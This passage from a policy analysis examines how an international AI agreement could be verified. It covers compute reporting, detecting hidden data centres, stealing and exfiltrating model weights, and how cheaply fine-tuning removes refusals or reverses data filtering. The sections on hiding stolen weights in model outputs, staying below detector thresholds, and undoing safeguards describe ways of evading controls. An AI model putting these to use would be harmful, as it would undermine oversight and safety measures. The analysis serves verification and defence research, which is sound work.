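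*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log every job with its user, chip type and running time, sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In a hypothetical example, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to customers, 7 percent is idle, and the rest goes to safeguards and other research. The company would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a mislabelled project used 10 percent of the compute in that class, 30 draws would have a 96 percent chance of including it, but the auditor would still have to recognise from the company's description that it was mislabelled.

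Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail, so the 6 percent figure is best treated as a goal.

If the 6 percent error applies to all compute, a company with 100,000 GB200s could have 6,000 unaccounted for, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months. A company with a million could have 60,000 unaccounted for and get there in 19 days. Because the same percentage error becomes more dangerous as companies grow, an agreement would do better to limit the error in chip-hours rather than as a percentage.

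The two-week reporting period also delays detection. If a violation began at the start of a period and the audit took another two weeks, detection would take four weeks, about as long as the fastest breakout. The disclosures are much better suited to their original purpose of slowing companies down. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. A company that exceeded the cap by a few percentage points for a month would gain little, so auditors would have time to find the violation.

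### Searching for hidden sites

None of these checks helps with an undeclared data centre. According to Baker, the IAEA's original nuclear inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones, although each secret programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. The stronger system under the Additional Protocol had no known major failures when Baker wrote in 2023. That record is encouraging but limited, because few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under the protocol, and any programme that stayed secret would not appear in it.

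Nuclear inspectors usually learn of secret sites through tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, rather than by searching. The inspectors then ask to visit. Baker advises governments to set up a limited AI inspection system early, whose powers they can expand quickly, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones.

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes estimating a site's capacity by combining satellite images with information on chip types and efficiency. Its images of Abilene in September 2025 showed two buildings that were probably in full operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth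 with Satellite Imagery* describes such images as a useful independent check on lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy.

A new site takes at least four months to build, so monthly satellite images would give analysts several chances to notice it. They could easily miss a site below 10 megawatts, however. At the Abilene data center's ratio of about 2 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt site holds 5,000 GB200s and would need about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a rough lower bound on the breakout time of a single site too small for satellites to find reliably, and it will fall as chips become more efficient.

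Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through supply records than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres, most of which hold no AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that if every new chip went into a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

That first search would be difficult. Epoch AI did not trace roughly 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular owner. It could attribute 1.12 million of these only to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests also examining the records of companies that supply other specialised data-centre equipment, but it expects well-hidden sites with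 strong security to be difficult to find by any of these methods.

Grid data could reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that even 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American households. The chips also run day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. In a sample of larger buildings, fewer than 1 percent had demand as steady as an AI cluster's.

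Utilities already do similar work. Sacramento's electricity company once gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the 16-chip cluster would use. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at up to 4,000 sites. The province's utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers paid for, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

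Meter data would not settle every case, so inspectors would still have to visit some buildings. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the United States would need around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as its workplace safety agency makes now. The study leaves out power generated off the grid. It also concerns a government searching its own territory, and a government running the secret project would be unlikely to cooperate.

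Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people know about a project and each independently has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing it. The chance that at least one does so is 87 percent within a year but only about 49 percent within four months, so whistleblowers are much better protection against slow projects than against fast ones. If AI did more of the research, fewer people would need to know and a leak would be less likely.

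### Does splitting up a training run make it harder to find?

In distributed training, several sites each work on part of a run and periodically exchange updates. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they consider that too little to stand out. A determined government could easily afford the run even if splitting it added 30 percent to the cost.

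But inspectors need to find only one of the 20 sites to have evidence of a violation. If they have a 10 percent chance of finding each site, and the chances are independent, they have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site is 1 percent, that falls to 18 percent. If inspectors would find a single large site 90 percent of the time, splitting the run helps the cheat only if it brings the chance per site below about 11 percent. With satellites alone, the chance of finding a 6-megawatt site might well be that low. With good grid data and a working whistleblower programme, inspectors could probably do better.

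However, the chances of finding each site may not be independent. Sites under the same management are likely to have the same security, so inspectors might find several or none.

Published estimates of how long such a search would take are scarce. Parshall sets a target of a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years. The two-year limit is based on the longest training run worth starting, since a later run with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one. Parshall assumes that an agreement has slowed algorithmic progress to 50 percent a year. If compute needs kept falling by two-thirds a year instead, the same calculation would give inspectors about ten months.

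### How often should inspectors check?

A simple rule is to check at least four times during the shortest plausible breakout. Two checks would then fall in the first half, even if the violation began just after a check. If each had an 80 percent chance of finding the violation, together they would have a 96 percent chance, and at least half the breakout time would remain to confirm the result and respond.

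| Breakout route | Shortest estimate | Check at least every | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 100,000 running GB200s to training | 1 month | Week | Usage records, sensors, repeated jobs |
| Install 100,000 GB200s in a finished building | 3 months | 3 weeks | Chip registry, deliveries, site visits |
| Build a site for 100,000 GB200s | 5 months | 5 weeks | Satellite images, permits, supply records |
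| Train on 10,000 hidden GB200s | 4 months | Month | Satellite images, grid data, tips |
| Train on 1,000 hidden GB200s | 2 years | 6 months | Grid data, chip tracing, tips |

All but the first of these intervals fall roughly within the range of the nuclear timeliness goals, from a month to a year. Inspectors could meet the second and third soon after an agreement began, because a registry and satellite images need little new technology. They could not meet the first without reliable ways to check what chips are doing. Until those exist, the parties would have to limit connections between chips, switch some chips off, or keep technically skilled inspectors on site with access to the code.

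For hidden sites, each interval covers one new review of all the evidence, and a single review is unlikely to have an 80 percent chance of finding a site. A site with 10,000 GB200s would draw about 20 megawatts, so satellites should have a good chance of finding it if the building is new. A site with 1,000 would draw about 2 megawatts, and satellites would probably miss it. Parshall's search could take as long as the smaller site needs to finish its training run. To have the same chance of finding that site by the run's halfway point, inspectors would have to search twice as fast, which in the United States could mean around 60,000 visits a year.

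## What happens to breakout time when model weights can be copied?

Estimates of breakout time based on computing power assume that a cheater must train the forbidden model. Someone who obtains a copy of a finished model skips the training, the experiments before it, and most of the corrections after it. The owner still has the original, so inspectors who check the owner's files will find nothing missing. Copying therefore shortens breakout time (B) and lengthens detection time (D).

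### Why accounting fails

When someone steals plutonium, the loss adds to the material unaccounted for (MUF) in the plant's accounts. If a thief copies a company's only file of model weights, the company started with one file, recorded nothing coming in or going out, and still has one file, so MUF is zero no matter how many times the file is stolen. More frequent inventories and better instruments wouldn't help, because there is no loss to measure.

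Inspectors also can't work out how many copies ought to exist. They can use the size and running time of a country's reactors to estimate the most plutonium it could have made. But a single training run can supply any number of copies at almost no cost.

The IAEA uses seals and cameras to back up its accounts of nuclear material. For model weights, inspectors would have to rely entirely on this kind of surveillance to notice someone making a copy, moving it or running it.

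Copying a model's weights can save a great deal of time. A group with 16 GB200s would need almost 200 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but those chips are enough to run one of today's largest open-weight models.

### How many chips does a copy need?

That model is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It consists of 2.8 trillion numbers. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size because it is K3 with more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per number and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The cloud company Hyperstack measured K3's published files at 1.56 terabytes.

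The chips must hold the whole file in memory and leave room for the work in progress, so memory sets the minimum number of chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a widely used program for running models, recommends 8 of Nvidia's B300 chips or at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. Hyperstack also ran the model on 32 H100s, for $64 an hour in rent.

| Chip | One copy of Kimi K3 | 10,000 copies |
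|---|---|---|
| B300 | 8 | 80,000 |
| B200 | 16 | 160,000 |
| H100 | 32 | 320,000 |

At Abilene's ratio of about 2 kilowatts per chip, 160,000 B200s would draw 320 megawatts, far too much to hide from satellites. Running 10,000 copies on H100s would take 320,000 chips, slightly more than the roughly 300,000 that Plan A estimates would remain untraced. A single copy is much easier to hide. Its 32 H100s would be double the draft treaty's limit for undeclared clusters, but they would fit in an ordinary building and draw only about 50 kilowatts, including cooling.

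However, 10,000 AI workers don't need 10,000 copies, because one copy can serve many users at once. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* describes tests in which each B300 chip processed 6,083 tokens (words or parts of words) per second while every user received 50 per second. The total includes text the model reads as well as text it writes, so dividing it by 50 would overstate the number of users. If the model wrote one token in twenty, each chip would support about six workers, and 10,000 workers would need about 1,600 chips and 205 copies. A site that size would draw 3 or 4 megawatts, and satellites would probably miss it.

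The need for chips is therefore a real obstacle to only some uses of a stolen model. Helping a few people with a biological weapon takes only one copy of the model, which a group could run on rented chips for about $46,000 a month. Replacing a large research staff takes hundreds or thousands of chips, plus more for the experiments. The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer chips matched frontier performance within a year.

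### How long does it take to steal the file?

Kimi K3's files would take 21 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and would fit on a portable drive. Their size delays a thief only if the owner restricts how much data can leave its systems. In May 2025, Anthropic announced such restrictions for its most capable models.

A company that serves customers can't cut off outgoing data completely. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied a thief who controls one of the company's servers and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The number of days this takes is

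S / (R × f),

where S is the size of the file, R is the amount of data the company sends out each day, and f is the share of it that the thief can use without detection. For a file of 1,000 gigabytes and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, a thief who could use all of it would finish in a day.

To reduce f, the company reruns some customers' questions on a separate, trusted server. A model chooses its words partly at random, using numbers that a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. With the same seed, the trusted server should produce almost the same answer. A few differences are normal because chips round numbers slightly differently, and the thief has to hide the stolen data in those differences. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters (the learned numbers), this check brought f below 0.5 percent, which lengthens the theft from one day to more than 200 days.

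The delay depends on how much data the company sends out. A file the size of Kimi K3's would take 312 days to copy out of a company that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, but 31 days if the company sends 10,000.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a method that detects weights being leaked through a model's answers by combining weak evidence from many of them. If the traffic stays similar to the harmless sample used to set up the method, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 percent. Against a thief who did not know the seed, it raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. A thief who knew the seed could sometimes escape detection for all 250 answers in the test by leaking no more than a few hundredths of a bit per token.

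At 0.03 bits per token, leaking Kimi K3 would take about 420 trillion tokens, or more than a year for a service that generated a trillion a day. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates could slow theft enough to protect whole models, but not small secrets. A training recipe is small enough to leak this way, and it would spare a cheat most of the experiments. Both studies used models at most about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3, so error rates could differ at the frontier.

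Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a leak lasting months or years may be harmless because the model will be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. That is reasonable while companies keep releasing better models, but much less so during a pause, when the best permitted model could stay the best for years. A slow theft could then still be worthwhile, and the owner would need to keep f low for as long as the agreement lasted.

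### How secure are the weights?

Besides sending weights out in answers to customers, a thief could steal a backup, break into the systems where engineers develop the model, or recruit an employee. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for weights, which Rinberg and colleagues summarise.

| Level | Whom it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
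| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers |

Rinberg and colleagues present their method as a way to move from SL3 to SL4 and as a basis for SL5. A treaty between great powers would need SL5, the top level, because the likely thieves are intelligence agencies that would treat a frontier model as a top priority. If security is weaker, training time is a poor estimate of breakout time, because a state could steal a model sooner than it could train one.

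All of these defences depend on the owner wanting to keep the weights in. A government that planned to break an agreement could order a company to copy its own model to a hidden site. To prevent that, foreign inspectors would need some control over what leaves the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping weights inside a highly secure data centre and monitoring it closely. This is difficult because inspectors would have to watch every way out, including drives carried by staff, while the company served millions of customers through the network.

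### Can anyone prove that a model is gone?

An inspector can watch an engineer erase a drive and confirm afterwards that it is empty, but this proves only that one copy is gone. To verify that a model no longer exists, inspectors would have to account for every copy anyone had made, including backups, copies on servers in other countries, and snapshots from late in training that work almost as well as the final version.

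Inspectors can catch a cheat who splits a training run among 20 sites by finding just one of the sites, but to make sure a model has been deleted, they have to find every copy of its weights. If a company has 20 copies and inspectors have an independent 95 percent chance of finding each, they have a 36 percent chance of finding them all. Even at 99 percent per copy, they would miss at least one about 18 percent of the time.

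Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and search declared computers for matching files, but this would catch only careless cheats, because changing a single number in the file would change an ordinary fingerprint without noticeably affecting the model. Transfer logs and interviews with engineers would help more, though logs can't show copies made before logging began.

Deletion would be much easier to verify for a model that had been under joint guard since the start of training. If inspectors were confident that no copy had left the data centre, destroying the copies inside would be enough. It is too late to do this for existing models, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on catching a surviving copy in use, by checking which models are running in declared data centres and searching for undeclared chips. A copy on a drive in a safe would escape both checks, and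 its owner could wait for the agreement to weaken before using it.

### Open-weight models set a floor

Deleting a model's weights does little once the developer has published them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, monitor its users or update its safeguards. An agreement could still ban companies from offering the model, but anyone who had downloaded it could keep it. If a published model can already achieve a result, the breakout time for that result is the time it takes to download the weights and find chips to run them on.

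The height of this floor depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their scores on an index that combines many tests. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November 2026, its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

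Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. For hacking skills, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

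The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests are probably the better guide to what it can do. All of these comparisons leave out closed models that companies have not released.

A lag of several months gives governments little time to stop a dangerous ability from spreading. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. By September the Chinese company Zhipu AI had published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong cyberattack abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64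 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also found that the safeguards of earlier open-weight models hardly hindered its testing. Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Even so, a government that wanted to stop such abilities from spreading would have had about five months to ban publication.

A ban on new open-weight releases would stop the floor from rising but could not lower it. It would be fairly easy to verify because such releases are public by definition.

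### Learning from another model's answers

A competitor can also get some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error, which can save much research and computing.

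Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to roughly 4 gigabytes of text, less than 0.3 percent of the size of Kimi K3's files, and the company sends them to paying customers as part of its normal service. It can look for accounts that ask unusually many varied questions, but a determined competitor could spread its questions over thousands of accounts.

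Distillation is still a poorer route than theft. The competitor needs a reasonably capable model of its own to start from, and it can learn only from the outputs it can get from the stronger model. If the stronger model refuses to help with biological weapons, the competitor can't learn that directly from its answers. But it could still use them to train general skills in science and programming, which would shorten the remaining work towards a forbidden result. An estimate of breakout time should therefore assume that a cheat starts somewhere above the open-weight floor if it has had customer access to a better model.

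### Would destroying weights lengthen breakout time?

The September 2026 proposal to destroy the most capable models would lower everyone's starting point towards the level of open-weight models. Its author estimated that open-weight models were six to eight months behind. If the lag is three or four months, as the general indices suggest, the gain in breakout time would be roughly half as large, although destroying unreleased models as well could add more.

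For the companies that built the models, the gain should be measured by how long it would take them to train the model again, not by the lag, because they would still have the training data and the recipe. That time depends on how many chips they keep under the agreement. The figures below are for a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and, like Kimi K3, needs 16 GB200s to run.

| Chips left running | Time to train the model again | Copies the chips could run |
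|---|---|---|
| 100,000 GB200s | 12 days | 6,250 |
| 10,000 GB200s | 4 months | 625 |
| 1,000 GB200s | 3 years | 62 |

Destroying the weights would delay a breakout by little more than the few weeks needed for retraining and finishing work if 100,000 chips remained, but by years if only 1,000 remained and no copy of the weights survived. Removing chips alone would leave the finished model available to anyone with 16 chips. Destroying weights and removing chips therefore work much better together than separately.

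The strongest reason to destroy a model is that nobody can steal it afterwards. A state without the recipe would have to develop the model on its own, which could take much longer than retraining. However, competitors would still have any answers they had already collected for distillation and any models they had trained on those answers.

Destroying models also makes cheating more rewarding. As an invented example, suppose the United States and China both have models 12 months from a forbidden result, while open-weight models are 16 months away. If both countries destroy their best models, each has a breakout time of 16 months. If one secretly keeps a copy, it is still 12 months away and has a four-month lead over a rival that complied. Under a simple freeze, a hidden copy would give neither country a lead, because both could lawfully keep their models.

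Each government would therefore want strong evidence that the other had destroyed every copy of its models before agreeing to destroy its own, and this is the evidence inspectors are least able to provide. Moving the weights into jointly guarded data centres and erasing all other copies would be less risky. A government that later discovered cheating could then recover its own model, so it would lose less from complying. But both governments would have to trust the guards, and a hidden copy would still give its owner an advantage until the other side recovered its model.

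## How much capability can fine-tuning add or restore?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further. If negotiators permit a model because it fails the tests for a forbidden ability, they therefore need to know how close it is to passing them. A model's latent capability is what it does not show in ordinary tests but could do after modest further training or with better tools.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release. The model scored zero on written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training, it scored higher than human experts.

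A model may score low on a capability test for three reasons. Testers may have failed at elicitation, which means finding the instructions, tools or number of attempts that bring out an ability. Safety training may be suppressing the ability. Or the model may never have learned it. Models with the same score can therefore have very different breakout times.

### Abilities that testers have not brought out

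In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues gathered published results on ways to improve a model after training and converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model with a new tool scores as well as one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates how much extra training compute would be needed to match the gain from various improvements made after training. For most of them, the answer was more than 5 times the original compute, and for some, more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. With about 0.1 percent, one team taught a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and it beat GPT-3, which had taken 20 times as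 much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Some improvements required no training at all. On many tests, telling a model to reason step by step helped as much as increasing training compute more than 9 times, although each answer then took about ten times as much compute.

If such gains were still available, a permitted model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could do some tasks as well as one trained with 10²⁶. But the gains were often narrow, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. Developers have since built most of these techniques into their products, so current models' scores already reflect them.

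The hacking half of OpenAI's study suggests that little may remain to be gained once a developer has done this. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges and gave it a terminal and a web browser. Its improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and other ways of eliciting the ability added no more than four percentage points. Most failures occurred because the model wasted time on slow commands or abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with hacking.

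### Abilities that safety training suppresses

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes this training as a behavioural "wrapper" around the model's abilities. Some developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, a technique known as unlearning.

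*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that someone who has a model's weights can consistently undo existing techniques for suppressing its capabilities with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, 300 steps of the size used in the paper come to about 10 million tokens and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in under 20 minutes. A larger model would take longer, but for a state, restoring the capabilities this way adds practically nothing to breakout time.

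OpenAI's researchers likewise brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero without harming its scores on general science questions. In biology, most of the improvement came from ending refusals and training the model to use a browser. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3, one of the company's closed models, on only one, by one point.

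According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version fell short of its "High" level. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI then published the model.

This kind of test is much more useful for an agreement than a test of the model as its developer supplies it, because it estimates what a cheat could get out of the weights. But the estimate is only a lower limit. Wallace and colleagues point out that they used fairly small training sets and basic tools, and did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

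### Abilities the model never learned

Filtering training data is meant to create a wider gap, because a model cannot simply resume doing something it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents about dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. They then tested the models on facts related to biological threats, after discarding questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology. (On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent.)

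The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on these questions and about as well on everything else. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, over ten times as much as the best safeguards applied after training could withstand.

But even with a tenfold increase, fine-tuning took little compute. By the same rule of 6 FLOP per parameter, the whole run took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used for the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had a suitable dataset and knew how to fine-tune a model.

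Maiwald and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment on models that predict the properties of proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data, measured what the models lost, and then trained them on the missing proteins. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, recovered almost completely after training on about a billion tokens of protein data. This took 14 to 24 exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP), or 12 to 20 hours on one H100, and cost $47 to $79.

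The filter's effect was also uneven. Retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral protein sequences, while its predictions of mutation effects hardly changed for some other virus families. A filtered model can therefore have a low average score and still keep a particular ability almost intact.

Filtering seems to work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents reduced the equivalent compute by a factor of only about 30.

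The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned from the filtered text. It doesn't measure how hard it would be to teach the model medicine afterwards, so it doesn't imply years of breakout time. The model already knows grammar, general biology and how to reason about a question, so a cheating party would only have to teach it the missing subject. Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring a capability took few resources, even where filtering had reduced it most.

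An attacker may not need to train the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones. Another safeguard applied after training prevented this, but nothing they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Filtering therefore protects best against the misuse of knowledge that is hard to find. If the knowledge is secret, collecting it could take far longer than the fine-tuning, and breakout time would depend mainly on how well its owners guard it.

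Removing only some of a model's biology training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared it with a similar model trained on the full datasets.

### What did Moonshot's cut achieve?

Moonshot AI is one of the few developers to have published results for a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, both with and without some of its training data. Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at hacking with more post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the public version's training and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

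Moonshot's in-house test measures whether a model can turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks, with three attempts at each. A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro whose hacking skills had not been cut solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the public version solved 81 percent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The additional post-training raised the score by 57 percentage points, and the cut removed about a sixth of that gain.

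Whether the cut lengthens breakout time depends on where an agreement sets its capability limit. If it forbids models that solve half of these tasks, both versions exceed the limit, and breakout takes as long as downloading the public one. If the limit is 95 percent, neither version reaches it. The cut brings the model under the limit only if the limit is between 81 and 90.5 percent.

Suppose the threshold is 85 percent. A cheat with the public version would have to collect security tasks and train the model on them. Nobody has published what that would cost, but the model already solves four-fifths of the tasks. It would be easier to download DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scores 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count, so the cut adds no breakout time at this threshold.

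Moonshot made the cut for a different reason, which was to keep open-weight models from extending what the most capable AI can do in hacking. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The cut may help with that goal, but it does not make the public model safe to build on.

The rise from 33.3 percent is the more worrying result for an agreement. K3.1 Pro has the same base model as K3. Anyone who tested K3 on Moonshot's tasks in the summer of 2026 would have seen it fail two-thirds of them, but by October Moonshot had a version that could solve nine-tenths. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also got only 32 percent from K3 on a different test, ExploitBench.

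OpenAI's failure to improve gpt-oss at hacking probably differs from this result because its training was narrower. OpenAI trained its model on a few hundred challenges in one field, while Moonshot AI describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, with "substantially larger" post-training compute than K3 received. That probably improved general skills that gpt-oss lacked, such as persistence and managing long tasks. A cheat who wanted to repeat it would need a capable laboratory, a broad set of tasks and many chips. Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips it used, so outsiders cannot work out how long this would take.

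### How often should developers test their models?

Developers face a timing problem similar to the one nuclear inspectors face, because a model that is still improving may cross a dangerous threshold between two tests. Some developers' safety policies set a maximum interval between tests. These limits are the closest existing AI counterpart to the IAEA's timeliness goals. Early versions of the policies measured the interval in both effective compute and time.

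| Policy | Test after this growth in effective compute | Test after this much fine-tuning progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months |

Anthropic used calendar time for fine-tuning because it had no better way to measure that kind of progress.

The later policies rely less on fixed multiples. Google DeepMind committed in its February 2025 framework to test its most powerful models regularly and to set an alert threshold low enough to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next test. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under the third version of its policy, from February 2026.

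Unlike a calendar interval, a testing interval based on effective compute shortens automatically when progress speeds up. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. A fourfold increase then takes about seven months, and a model gains a factor of 3.2 between tests held six months apart. If the pace doubles, so that growth is a hundredfold a year, the fourfold increase takes less than four months, and the gain over six months rises to a factor of 10. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, so this concern is not just theoretical.

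The interval between tests also has to fit within the safety margin. In 2023 Anthropic planned for its tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level, so that a fourfold increase between tests would not take it past that level. Davidson and colleagues recommended a similar "safety buffer" to allow for improvements that others might find after a model's release. They estimated that one good improvement could be worth a factor of 20 on some tasks, which would exceed a sixfold buffer.

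An agreement could combine a sixfold buffer with the inspection rule suggested earlier, by requiring four tests in the time a model takes to cross the buffer. At tenfold growth a year, crossing it takes about nine months, so there would be a test about every ten weeks. At hundredfold growth, there would be one every five weeks, which would be demanding if each test included a serious attempt at fine-tuning.

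None of this works once a developer has published the weights, because the developer cannot recall them if a later test goes badly. The safety margin at release therefore has to cover everything anyone will later learn to do with the model.

### Can inspectors see fine-tuning?

Compute monitoring would miss almost every attempt to restore an ability and would catch only the larger attempts to add one. The draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is far above the compute needed to fine-tune the small models in these studies.

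| Work | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the 10²² threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a safeguard added after training, 6.9 billion parameters | about 4 × 10¹⁷ | 25,000 times smaller |
| O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning of a filtered model | about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 800 times smaller |
| Restore viral proteins to a 3-billion-parameter model | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 400 to 700 times smaller |
| Further training with 1 percent of gpt-oss-120b's original compute | about 5 × 10²² | 5 times larger |
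| Spend $1 million on H100s at $4 an hour | about 3.6 × 10²³ | 36 times larger |

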